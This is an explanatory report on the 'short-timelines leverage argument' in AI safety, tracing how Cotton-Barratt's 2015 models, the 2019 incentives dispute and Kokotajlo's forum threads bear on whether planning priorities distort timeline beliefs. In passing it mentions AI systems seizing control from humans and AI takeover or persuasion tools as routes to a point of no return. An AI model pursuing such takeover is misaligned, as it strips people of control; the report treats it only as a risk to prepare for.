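# The short-timelines leverage argument and its effect on AI timeline beliefs

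## What the argument says, and how a priority differs from a belief

The short-timelines leverage argument is about how people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, should divide their time and money. On this argument, they should favor scenarios in which very powerful AI arrives soon, even if a later arrival is more likely, because a given amount of work does more good if AI arrives soon. A 2015 report first put the reasoning into a formula. Since then the argument has circulated mostly among AI safety researchers and in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

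Over the same period, surveys of AI researchers show a consistent shift toward earlier dates, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). An argument about where to put effort may also have nudged what people say they expect. Investigating this requires separating a priority from a belief, and people tend to blur the two in ordinary talk. Someone who says "I'm planning for 2028" may think 2028 is likely, or may think it has a one-in-six chance but deserves most of the attention.

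### Timelines, credence, leverage and decision weight

A person's AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI will arrive. A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a single claim, for example 20% to the claim that such AI will exist by the end of 2030. People often summarize a timeline as a single year, usually the median, which leaves out most of the distribution. Someone with a median of 2035 may still assign 20% to arrival before 2030 and another 20% to arrival after 2060.

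The level of AI matters as much as the date. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, but forecasters use many different thresholds. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, dates its scenarios by when AI can do all the work of AI research. The meaning of "soon" has also changed, from within twenty years in the 2015 report to by the end of 2027 in Forethought's note.

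Leverage is the expected good that a unit of effort does, given that a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. With that in hand, the argument is short:

1. A scenario's claim on effort is its probability multiplied by the good that a unit of effort does in it.
2. A unit of effort does more good if powerful AI comes soon than if it comes late.
3. So early scenarios deserve more effort than their probability alone suggests.

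Step 1 is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and the disagreement is about step 2. Forethought records two reasons people usually give for it. The first is that early scenarios are more neglected. Less total work will have been done by the time a solution is needed, so each person's contribution counts for more. The second is that AI systems are more likely to seize control from humans if AI comes soon, which leaves more risk to remove. On the other hand, longer timelines give the field time to grow its resources and understand the problem better before the critical period. Step 2 is an empirical claim that logic alone can't settle, and it could be true for some kinds of work and false for others.

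An example with invented numbers shows the effect and limits of step 3. Suppose early arrival has a credence of 20% and late arrival 80%, and an hour's work does three times as much good in the early scenario. Multiplying credence by leverage gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become decision weights of about 43% and 57%, the shares of effort that each scenario should get. The early scenario's weight is more than double its credence but still smaller than the late scenario's. It exceeds half only if the leverage advantage is greater than the odds against early arrival, which here are four to one. With an advantage of five, it is about 56%.

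Splitting effort in proportion to these products is a simplification. The split is exactly right when each doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same benefit, so that each extra hour helps less than the one before. That is a reasonable approximation for research, where people tend to pick the most promising problems first. If every extra hour helped equally, it would be best to put all effort into the scenario with the larger product.

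### Leverage and urgency

The leverage argument often appears alongside a different argument, which is that work for early scenarios is urgent because it must happen now or never, while work for late ones can wait. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, gives two separate reasons to favour working on near-term risks to humanity's survival. The first is that people see the near future more clearly and so aim their efforts better, which is a reason to think that leverage is higher. The second is that only people working now can address near-term risks, whereas others can deal with future risks later. This second reason concerns the order of work and amounts to the urgency argument.

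People can prioritize short timelines without believing they are likely, and vice versa. For example, a research group at the end of 2026 might assign a 20% chance to powerful AI arriving at the end of 2030 and an 80% chance to it arriving at the end of 2045.

Suppose the most useful job for the 2045 scenario is an international inspection system that will take nineteen years to negotiate and build, and the most useful job for the 2030 scenario is better security at AI companies. Both jobs have to start now, so neither is more urgent. Suppose also that a year of one researcher's work does six times as much good in the 2030 scenario. Multiplying each scenario's probability by its leverage then gives 1.2 for 2030 and 0.8 for 2045. The early scenario therefore gets 60% of the effort, entirely because of its higher leverage.

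Suppose instead that a finished job does the same good in both scenarios, but each scenario has its own list of jobs, and either list would keep the whole group busy for four years. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the group will have fifteen more years to get through the 2045 list. A day spent on that list in 2027 therefore only brings forward work that the group would have done anyway, while a day spent on the 2030 list has one chance in five of mattering. So the group should spend all of its first four years on the 2030 list, even if a finished job did only half as much good in the 2030 scenario.

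One could treat urgency as part of leverage by counting only what a day's work adds today beyond what the same work would add later. The late list would then have roughly zero leverage in 2027. But the two arguments are worth keeping separate because different facts would undermine them. Faster growth in the field's money and skill would weaken the leverage argument. The urgency argument fails wherever preparation for late scenarios has to start early, and Forethought points out that people cannot put off all such work without some loss. Outreach to students takes a long time to produce results, and so would building an AI safety field in China. The urgency argument also stops applying if 2030 ends without powerful AI, because the imaginary group then turns to the 2045 list and stays there.

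### Why the argument gives no reason to raise a credence

Neither argument is evidence about when AI will arrive. A homeowner can insure against fire without expecting one. If her house is worth $300,000 and she thinks the chance of losing it this year is one in a thousand, her expected loss is $300. She still pays a $500 premium, because money would matter far more to her in the year the house burned down than in an ordinary year. This is a form of leverage, since a dollar does more good in the unlikely scenario. It leads her to buy more protection than the probability alone would justify, but the probability is still one in a thousand. Finding frayed wiring would give her a reason to revise that estimate, but the size of her premium would not.

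If she let the premium raise her estimate, she would count the stakes twice. In the example with 20% credence and triple leverage, the early scenario had a decision weight of 43%. If someone mistakes that figure for a credence and applies the triple leverage again, the weight rises to 69%, and another round makes it 87%. The odds triple each time, from 1:4 to 3:4 to 9:4 to 27:4, without any new evidence about AI.

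Probably nobody knowingly counts leverage twice in their own head. It is easier to imagine this happening between people. A researcher might say that a team is planning around 2028, a date that already accounts for leverage, and a colleague might mistake it for a forecast and apply a leverage multiplier again. The arithmetic can't show whether this has happened on a scale that matters, which would take historical evidence.

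It is proper for beliefs to influence priorities. Someone who comes to think, on good evidence, that early AI is likely should plan for it more. At a credence of 80%, they would hardly need the leverage argument to do so. If a community talks a great deal about early scenarios and also believes in them, the belief may have come first, which is why the order of events matters.

### Inside views, all-things-considered views and deference

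Stated credences also differ in how much they reflect other people's opinions. An inside view is the credence a person reaches from their own reasoning, before allowing for what others think. (Psychologists also use the phrase for a forecast based on the details of a case instead of a record of similar cases.) An all-things-considered view is the person's credence after they give weight to others' opinions too. A forecaster might reach 40% for powerful AI by 2030 from their own reasoning, then settle on 25% because several colleagues they respect say 10%.

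The distinction is older than the current debate. The EA Forum entry *Independent impression*, whose title is its term for what this report calls the inside view, traces the distinction to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's. In 2009, two other writers proposed that people keep this kind of opinion separate from the kind that takes other people's views into account. The economist Robin Hanson liked the idea but thought the boundary was hard to draw. For example, it is unclear whether someone who has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia, or someone who dimly remembers doing so long ago, holds an impression of their own or a borrowed belief. The boundary is even harder to draw for AI timelines, because hardly anyone has personally checked all the evidence about chips, algorithms and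 benchmarks.

Deference means adopting another person's credence, or moving toward it, because that person holds it. This differs in principle from being persuaded by their argument, but in practice people may mistake deference for persuasion. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022, warned that listeners who hear technical reasons for a date may think the reasons convinced them when they were really just trusting the speaker. The post expresses a suspicion that few of the people who report timelines have formed their own, and that the community's knowledge may come from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

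There is a case for telling other people one's inside view while acting on one's all-things-considered view, because people who combine opinions can count the same evidence more than once. Another commenter described a simple rule in which people who have no earlier evidence on a claim multiply their own odds by the other person's. Someone who starts at even odds on a claim about early AI and talks to three people who each put it at 2:1 would move to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1, or from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. That is reasonable if the three reached their odds separately. If they all took their number from the same podcast, only the first multiplication is justified, and the answer should stay at 67%.

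### What would count as an unexplained shift

An unexplained shift is a change in stated credences that is larger than the available evidence about AI supports, or in a different direction. A large shift can be justified, and a small one can be unexplained if forecasts move slightly earlier while the evidence points to delay. To establish that a shift is unexplained, an observer needs the same people's answers to the same question at two dates, and an independent judgement of how far the evidence in between should have moved them. Statistical tests of belief change help with parts of this, but disagreements are usually about how to judge the evidence.

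For example, in November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then revised their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. Now all of them thought it likely to come in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress.

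In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replied that people were updating too quickly. METR's estimate is relevant to the automation of AI research, but it doesn't settle whether that automation leads to AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything. The objection is strong against readers who had doubted that step and dropped their doubts in November. It is weaker against Lifland and colleagues, whose model already included the link, so earlier automation also moved the later milestone forward. METR's estimate can therefore explain the same revision for some people but not for others, depending on what they believed beforehand. Even if people did update too quickly, that would not by itself show that the leverage argument was the cause.

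Other explanations have to be ruled out first, most obviously that the evidence really was that strong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd's own forecast, made in August 2025 and more bullish than most, was that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% that September. People whose forecasts had failed like that had good reason to revise their views substantially.

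An average can also move when nobody changes their mind. If five people hold a credence of 10% and five hold 40%, the average is 25%. If three of those at 10% lose interest and stop answering, it rises to 31%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with question wording and the influence of the first number respondents saw. It notes that one forecasting institute now questions a fixed panel of experts repeatedly, which helps to separate real changes of mind from noise.

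Copying is harder to detect, because it can look just like a shared response to news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described many people re-evaluating their timelines in response to METR's report. Presumably some of them read the report and some read one another. Both groups would have changed their timelines in the same fortnight and in the same direction, so the timing would not distinguish them, but any reasons they gave might.

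Forecasters also choose which number to publish. A forecaster may give an inside view one year and an all-things-considered view the next, switch to an easier milestone, or begin to assume that no government will intervene. The choice of summary statistic matters too, because timelines tend to have a long tail of late dates, which puts the most likely year earlier than the median. Todd makes this point about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, which depicted its authors' most likely year rather than their median. A reader who compares that year with a median someone else published earlier will think beliefs have shifted toward earlier dates, although part of the gap comes from the change of statistic.

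## 2014 to 2019: the first formal model, when early AI was thought unlikely

The year before anyone put the leverage argument into a formula, Ord (2014), a philosopher at Oxford, gave nearly the opposite advice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He thought people working on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should spend the next decade mainly on growing the field and choosing its direction, and leave most research on particular risks to the decades after that.

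Ord's reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. A person who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that the danger lay in some other part of AI, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. A change of course helps more the sooner it comes, and an hour spent recruiting people might yield a hundred hours of labor later. Some research also has to go through a long series of stages in order, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He still saw a place for early technical research, but as a means to these other ends, for example to win the field some academic credibility.

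Ord based this advice on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford. The median date they gave for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away. But the 2040 figure meant that AI was as likely to arrive before that year as after it, and the essay has no separate plan for an earlier arrival.

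A commenter picked at this within two days. If AI might come in 10 years or in 50, the commenter wrote, and a lot of safety research will happen more than 20 years from now, then someone working today may make up a larger share of the total effort if AI comes in 10. That is the neglectedness half of the leverage argument, without the arithmetic. (When a forum curator reopened the essay for discussion in January 2026, with a poll on whether the past decade should have put more into growth and less into research, one respondent's answer rested largely on a sense that people with short timelines dominated the conversation more than their case warranted.)

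### Why extra work counts for less when others will do more

Where Ord had asked when to do the work, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked which AI arrival dates it should target. Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher who had discussed the topic with Ord, distinguished two problems. In the AI-soon problem (S), people first have to deal with roughly human-level general AI within 20 years, so by about 2035. In the AI-later problem (L), they first face it in 20 to 70 years. He set aside the possibility that it would take longer, because current work would probably matter less then, and he admitted that the 20-year line was somewhat arbitrary.

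The model depends on an assumption about problems whose difficulty nobody knows even roughly. Cotton-Barratt had set it out in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a post from 2014. Suppose that a problem takes some fixed amount of work to solve, and that anything less achieves nothing. If people can't say to within a factor of ten how much that is, their probability should be spread fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude. Call the lowest plausible amount a and the highest b. With an exactly even spread, the chance of having solved the problem by the time total work reaches x is

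ln(x/a) / ln(b/a).

Every doubling of the total therefore adds the same chance of success. One more unit adds a chance equal to the slope of this curve, 1/(x × ln(b/a)), which is inversely proportional to x.

A solution might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, for example, with each tenfold increase in the total adding 25 percentage points to the chance of success. One extra year would then add about 0.11 points on top of 100 years, and about 0.011 points on top of 1,000. The total that matters is all the work done by the time people need the solution, including future work. If 1,000 researcher-years will eventually go into a problem, a volunteer who joins today adds the thousand-and-first, even if only five people have worked on it so far.

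The assumption can fail, and the Global Priorities Project post gives examples. A problem may require a large, predictable amount of labor, so that success is impossible with any less. This matters for the leverage argument because an early arrival of AI may not leave enough time for that labor. If making AI safe takes at least 5,000 researcher-years of routine engineering and an early arrival leaves time for only 1,000, an extra researcher-year in the early scenario does not improve the chance of success, however neglected the scenario is.

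### The direct-value model

With that assumption in place, the rest is short. Write p(X) for the probability of facing problem X, and m(X) for the chance that one more unit of work solves it. The value of that unit is v(X) = p(X) × m(X). For m(X), Cotton-Barratt used n(X)/r(X). Here r(X) is the total amount of relevant work that problem X will receive by the time it matters, if it turns out to be the problem people face. The term n(X) is a correction for nearsightedness, and measures how relevant a unit of today's work will prove to be. Dividing the value of AI-soon work by the value of AI-later work gives

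v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)].

The last fraction is inverted relative to the other two because a larger total makes each unit count for less. Ord used nearsightedness as a reason to postpone research, but here it is a reason to favor early scenarios, because people can see more clearly what would help in them.

Cotton-Barratt got the numbers from researchers at FHI. They gave eight estimates of the odds after a discussion, and five estimates of each of the other ratios without one. The fourth ratio is part of his other model, described next.

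| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of AI soon and of AI later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work to each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work each problem will receive | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done on each problem | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the ratio is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the AI-soon problem is worth about three times as much as one on the AI-later problem. In the terms of the previous section, the leverage advantage is 1.5 × 10 = 15, mostly because of neglectedness, and this more than outweighs the odds of about 4.5 to one against early arrival.

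### The growth model

The direct-value model treats the work that other people will do as fixed. Cotton-Barratt didn't believe that, because research attracts researchers. So he built another model at the opposite extreme, in which all growth in a field comes from the work already in it. In this model, if someone raises the total work done so far on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been.

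Logarithmic returns then have a neat consequence. A total that is 1% higher adds the same chance of success whether the total is 100 researcher-years or 100,000, so the date of the deadline drops out of the calculation. All that matters, apart from the odds, is how large a percentage one unit of work adds today, and a unit adds a larger percentage to a smaller pile. With h(X) for the work already done on problem X, the formula becomes

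v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)].

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the AI-later problem is worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt thought this model favored later scenarios too much, because it lets attention grow exponentially until the deadline without leveling off. He expected the truth to lie between the two results.

The models differ on which problem deserves the next unit of work, but each implies that early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability alone would give them. Even in the growth model, early scenarios have a leverage advantage of three, though this is too small to outweigh odds of 4.5 to one against them. People who cite the report for the claim that early scenarios should come first are relying on the direct-value model or something close to it.

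### How firm the numbers were

Other estimates from the same small group of people reverse both models' results. In the direct-value model, replacing only the estimate of total work with the lowest one, 1.4, lowers the result from 3.3 to about 0.46, which favors later scenarios by about two to one. Using the lowest estimate for every quantity makes AI-later work about eight times as valuable as AI-soon work, while using the highest makes AI-soon work about 150 times as valuable. In the growth model, two of the five estimates of past work, 6.5 and 10, are large enough to put early scenarios ahead at the median odds. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might turn a definite preference for one kind of work into a definite preference for the other.

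He also warned in an appendix that the assumption of logarithmic returns was "doing quite a bit of work". If the value of an extra unit fell with the square root of the total, instead of with the total itself, the tenfold difference in future work would contribute a factor of only about 3.2, and the direct-value answer would be 1.04, essentially a tie.

The result also changes as people act on it. Suppose the field had followed the advice and tripled the work that early scenarios would receive, without changing the total for later ones. The ratio of the later total to the early one would have fallen from 10 to 3.3, and the result from 3.3 to 1.1. Using the argument in a later year requires that year's figures for who is working on what, because the 2015 medians describe a field that had barely begun.

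Neither model has a term for how dangerous AI would be if it came early compared with late. The 3.3 therefore doesn't account for the idea that an early arrival leaves more risk to remove, which people now often give as a reason for leverage. Cotton-Barratt did consider two other omissions, differences in how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty and in how fast each field grows, and judged that neither was likely to change the answer much.

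He concluded that the models "weakly suggest" more focus on AI-soon scenarios. They support more firmly the conclusion that neither work for early scenarios nor work for later ones is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He favored a portfolio of separate efforts. He thought work for later scenarios should mainly try to attract more people, much as Ord had advised, while work for early ones should address technical problems directly and perhaps gamble on assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive.

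A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the forum post that announced the report, asked what AI-soon work would look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the most likely designs for advanced AI, ways to contain it, and good data sets of human values. He added that all of these could turn out to be useless.

### An unlikely scenario, and a warning about seeming to predict it

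Cotton-Barratt did not expect early AI when he made this case. He wrote that "almost everyone agrees" a later arrival was much more likely, and treated this as the obvious objection to his proposal. His example of a reasonable credence in early AI was 1%. His colleagues' estimates were much higher. Odds of 0.22 to one amount to 18%, assuming such AI arrives within 70 years, and the highest of the eight estimates amounts to 63%. So someone around FHI in 2015 thought early arrival was the more likely outcome, but the median respondent did not.

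The first formal version of the argument did not come from people who already believed AI was near and wanted a reason to act on that belief. If anything, early AI was neglected partly because it was generally thought unlikely. This is evidence against the view that the argument was only ever a rationalization of short timelines, but it doesn't show how the argument affected people who heard it repeatedly afterwards.

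Cotton-Barratt also observed that people hate to look silly, and that someone who spends twenty years preparing for AI that doesn't come will probably seem in hindsight to have wasted that time. Even if 1% was the right credence at the start, later observers who understand AI better may feel that the chance was always close to zero. People also like problems that are close and concrete, which favors work on early scenarios, but he suspected that on balance fear of embarrassment kept effort away from them.

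Cotton-Barratt also saw a danger in his recommendation. If AI-soon work grew too large and "communicates a confidence that AI is coming soon", the field might look foolish when AI didn't arrive on schedule, and would find it harder to get attention for the likelier case of later AI. He thought it should be possible to guard against this but didn't say how. He anticipated that outsiders might mistake a priority for a forecast, but he did not discuss whether the people doing the work might come to believe the forecast themselves.

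The report ended by calling for better estimates of the ratios, and funding for this followed. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, described a recommended grant of $119,670 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for a project to estimate how likely different arrival dates were and how nearsighted people tend to be. The project summary still assumed that society would probably not have to deal with superintelligent AI for many years. In an accompanying interview, Cotton-Barratt said that "we have more leverage over the near-term scenarios" because people can better judge what those scenarios will look like. In his model, that consideration contributed a factor of 1.5, compared with 10 for neglectedness. Kumar listed a workshop and further informal modeling as results, but no new values for the ratios.

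### The 2019 dispute over incentives

Four years after the report, Jessica Taylor raised a different worry about short timelines in an essay called *The AI Timelines Scam*. Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued that active pressures distort what people say about AI toward early dates. Businesses had reasons to promote the technology, and she pointed to a survey in which most technology executives expected a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, within about ten years. She also saw the criticism that the psychologist Gary Marcus received on Twitter for doubting deep learning as a sign of how the field treated skeptics. In her view, none of this required conscious lying, just as a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it has admitted to themselves what it is.

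The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in the comments. He accepted that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits and had not taken their dates from industry. He thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about biases toward long timelines and that, if so, the existence of Taylor's essay should not change anyone's view. He suggested a structured comparison of the pressures on each side instead, such as a survey asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor answered that she could not have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts don't refuse to hear one side's case just because the other side could present one too.

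Another commenter supplied much of the opposite essay that Alexander had in mind. This person wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, and that short ones seemed like hype. According to the commenter, many researchers feared that the field would lose funding and credibility if a bubble burst, especially those who had lived through earlier collapses of interest in AI, so they regarded long timelines as the scientifically respectable position. Cotton-Barratt had described a similar fear, of looking silly, in 2015. But someone else pointed out that nonprofits and academics have motives of their own, since a technology with great promise and great dangers is good business for anyone who sells guidance about it.

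So there were plausible pressures in both directions, and nobody in the exchange measured them. Some of Taylor's evidence also weakened under questioning. One researcher replied that she had quoted them out of context, and she apologized and linked to the correction. Motives are also weak evidence about whether a forecast is right. Six years later, a commenter returned to the thread and admitted to having greatly underestimated AI's practical impact, adding that the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

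Only a few comments in the dispute bear closely on the leverage argument. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, suggested that an argument for "weighting urgency in planning" might lead to "distorted" timelines while still being a rational response to uncertainty. This person wrote that if both an urgent concern and a distant one are possible, almost all of one's effort goes to the urgent one. Another participant didn't find that obvious and asked for the argument. Someone replied that the standard citation was Cotton-Barratt's report and quoted its passages on diminishing returns. They cautioned that the quotation was slightly unrepresentative, because the report largely left the question open and recommended a portfolio.

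The caution was fair, because nothing in either of Cotton-Barratt's models supports putting almost all effort into early scenarios as a general rule. The MIRI employee seems to have had the urgency argument in mind, and explained it with a kitchen example. Bread that has to be ready in an hour may need the oven on now, while coffee that has to be ready in fifteen minutes can wait for five, because it takes only ten to brew. The task with the later deadline can therefore be the more urgent one. By 2019, at least in this conversation, a report about leverage was serving as the standard reference for a claim about urgency, and readers needed a reminder of how tentative the report had been.

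The remark about distorted timelines is true of the date a group plans around, but not of its credences. The comment was speculative and gave no example of anyone whose beliefs had shifted in this way. A reply in the same thread gave the obvious safeguard, which is to work out the possible outcomes and their probabilities before weighing how good or bad each one would be.

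## 2020 to 2021: the argument returns as forecasts shorten

The leverage argument came up only in passing in the 2019 dispute. It got its own discussion on November 5, 2020, when Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) posted *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, asked readers for help weighing the argument.

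He began by writing that his timelines for transformative AI had been getting shorter, so he was rethinking his priorities, as were many of his colleagues. He then asked whether anything besides the probabilities should shift his plans toward an early or a late arrival. His example was neglectedness, which he thought might be a reason to act as if AI were coming soon more often than his credence alone would suggest.

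By Kokotajlo's own account, his forecast had shortened before this inquiry and prompted it. That counts against the leverage argument having caused his first move toward earlier dates, though this is one person's recollection, and the argument had already been around for five years. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt argued for preparing for early AI while thinking it unlikely, whereas Kokotajlo's forecast would have given him reason to plan for it even without the argument. Kokotajlo said in the replies that he was already dividing his plans according to his credences, and was inclined to give short timelines "a bit more" than that. His position was far weaker than the 2019 claim that almost all effort should go to the urgent scenario.

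Kokotajlo's EA Forum profile lists a series of posts titled "What to do about short timelines?". He argued that timelines are short in a separate series on LessWrong and in a 2021 summary of his main argument for AI within ten years. Someone trying to keep decisions about what to work on apart from beliefs about timelines would write about them separately, but one could still influence the other.

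### Why an early arrival might offer more influence

One respondent in the LessWrong thread suggested that AI safety would be neglected if AI came either soon or very late. If AI came in between, the field would have had time to build up research and researchers. A very late arrival, however, would probably follow an "AI winter", a collapse of interest in the technology, after which people might dismiss safety researchers as doomsayers. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a winter would make late scenarios less crowded than steady growth would, but not more neglected than early ones, because the work done before the winter would still count unless it was forgotten or turned out to be irrelevant.

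Another answer was that if AI came soon, people already had a good idea which companies would build it, and some of those worried about safety already worked there. A later system might come from a less sympathetic corporation or a national government. A skeptic asked how anyone could know who would build it, since Facebook or a trading firm could have the money and the incentive to build very capable models and might keep quiet about them. The defender gave rough odds for who would build AI if it came within seven years, with 40% for OpenAI, 20% for DeepMind and 40% for everyone else, which still left a large chance of an unexpected builder.

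The defender then admitted that they lacked the expertise to judge and were relying mostly on what other people had said. People can defer to others about leverage as well as about timelines. If a group takes both its timelines and its sense of who matters from the same few insiders, its decision weights depend on those insiders in two ways.

Another proposal was to discount the value of preparing for AI more heavily the further away it is, because a world war, a catastrophe or a breakdown in society's ability to reason together could wipe out the community's influence before AI arrived. At a risk of 3% a year, that influence would have about a 54% chance of lasting twenty years, so this alone would nearly halve the value of preparing for AI twenty years away.

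Some of that risk belongs in the credence, though. If humanity dies out in 2035, AI doesn't arrive in 2050, and a forecaster who has allowed for this has already lowered the probability of 2050. To mark 2050 down again for low leverage would count the same extinction twice. The discount properly covers only events that take away people's influence and still leave AI to arrive. (A forecaster who assumes away all disasters when stating a timeline can apply the whole discount, once.)

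Participants in the thread gave less weight to the considerations in favor of a late arrival. One participant noted that savings and salaries would grow, but didn't think money was the main constraint. Knowledge would grow too, yet if AI is near, people already know more about what it will look like, and the same participant guessed that these two effects roughly cancel. A late arrival might also allow designs that are more transparent and easier to make safe than the methods of 2020, which participants treated as a weak point in its favor. Hardly anyone offered numbers, and nobody repeated Cotton-Barratt's exercise of estimating each factor and multiplying them.

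### Whose influence, and over what

Kokotajlo also made a geographical argument. The longer transformative AI took, the more likely he thought it was that someone in Asia would build it, and he had much more influence in the West. His main critic in the thread pointed out that Kokotajlo had very little influence in either place. A person with a tiny share of a country's influence can gain or lose it almost regardless of how the country does, much as national income is a poor guide to what one citizen earns. The critic advised him to figure out how his work would affect anything.

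Kokotajlo answered that his ideas would have to pass through a chain of people to reach someone who builds AI or decides whether to deploy it. The chain was short in the United States, where a former boss of his shared a house with a top researcher at OpenAI. Kokotajlo also wrote in English. He thought this made him orders of magnitude more likely to do good in the United States than in China, but he expected the advantage to fade as power moved elsewhere and more people competed for attention.

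This partly answers the objection. Having a friend of a friend at OpenAI is a reason to expect more influence if OpenAI builds the AI, whatever happens to America's share. But it favors an early arrival only if such connections fade faster than he can make new ones, and the two disagreed about that. The critic thought that a community which invests heavily in learning is "playing the long game" and should gain influence over time. Kokotajlo accepted that it would grow in size, wealth and knowledge, but expected control of AI to pass from OpenAI and DeepMind to giant companies and government projects with prestigious academic advisers. The critic replied that a discount rate must be compared with a rate of return, so the question was whether the community could grow its influence faster than events eroded it.

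This came from a disagreement about how people would build AI. Kokotajlo thought AI development would come to resemble building a bigger airport or dam, where resources are the constraint. The critic believed that clever ideas mattered at least as much as resources, and that governments and giant firms are bad at trying out many ideas quickly. The critic also claimed to be much better at new paradigms than mainstream researchers, and so expected to matter most if AI came through a new insight. Kokotajlo associated that path with longer timelines. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still be right to prepare for different dates. Cotton-Barratt's ratios describe a typical unit of work, and the ratios may be different for someone with unusual skills or contacts.

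### Ignoring a black hole

Kokotajlo's other main argument was about warning shots, accidents or near misses that alert people to the danger while they can still act. He thought that the longer AI took to arrive, the more likely it was to improve suddenly at the end, because more computing power would have built up for whoever found the missing insight to use. A sudden jump would leave less time for warning shots, which he saw as the best hope, so he concluded that he could do more if AI arrived early.

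The critic objected that he couldn't control whether there would be any warning shots. Kokotajlo answered that he also couldn't control whether a black hole was heading for Earth, but he was still justified in acting as if there wasn't one, because if there was, "we're pretty screwed anyway".

He was right that a fact can affect the value of work even if nobody controls it, and nobody in the thread controlled when AI would arrive. The black hole also shows that a priority can differ from a belief, since people should leave it out of their plans however likely the astronomical evidence makes it.

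The comparison fits warning shots less well, as Kokotajlo granted, because work can still help without them. He supposed that the chance of success was 10% with warning shots and 1% without, and inferred that he would probably add more by focusing on the first case. Those figures aren't enough to show that, because leverage depends on how much extra work changes the chance of success. If a year of work raised the odds of success by a tenth in both cases, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to the 10% and 0.1 to the 1%, and he would be right. But if the chance without warning shots was low because nobody had worked on that case, the first year of work might add more there.

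Even if work is ten times as valuable when there are warning shots, it is much less than ten times as valuable when AI comes early, unless warning shots are nearly certain in one scenario and nearly impossible in the other. Suppose the chance of a warning shot is 60% if AI comes early and 40% if it comes late. If a year's work is worth 1 without a warning shot and 10 with one, it is worth 6.4 on average in the early scenario and 4.6 in the late one, or about 1.4 times as much if AI comes early.

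The analogy can also be turned against short timelines. The critic had already doubted that anyone could change much if AI was very close, because the companies would have a strong economic incentive and the technical pieces were basically public. If so, the very early scenario is the black hole. Another participant reasoned the same way, expecting to have little influence over AI that arrived within four years and so planning for later dates. This person also thought present-day planning would matter little for AI that came very late, and so favored a range of 4 to 25 years. On this view, leverage is highest for AI that arrives at some intermediate date.

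### A deadline defined by influence

In 2021, Kokotajlo asked what the next ten years would look like to people who thought AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, was at least twenty years away. In the discussion under *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away?*, he said he thought people should plan around the date of what he called the AI-induced point of no return, a period in which the value of intervening drops far below its present level. This could happen through an AI takeover, AI persuasion tools that wreck public reasoning, or research tools that make weapons of mass destruction easy to build. He expected this point to come before AI had visibly transformed the world.

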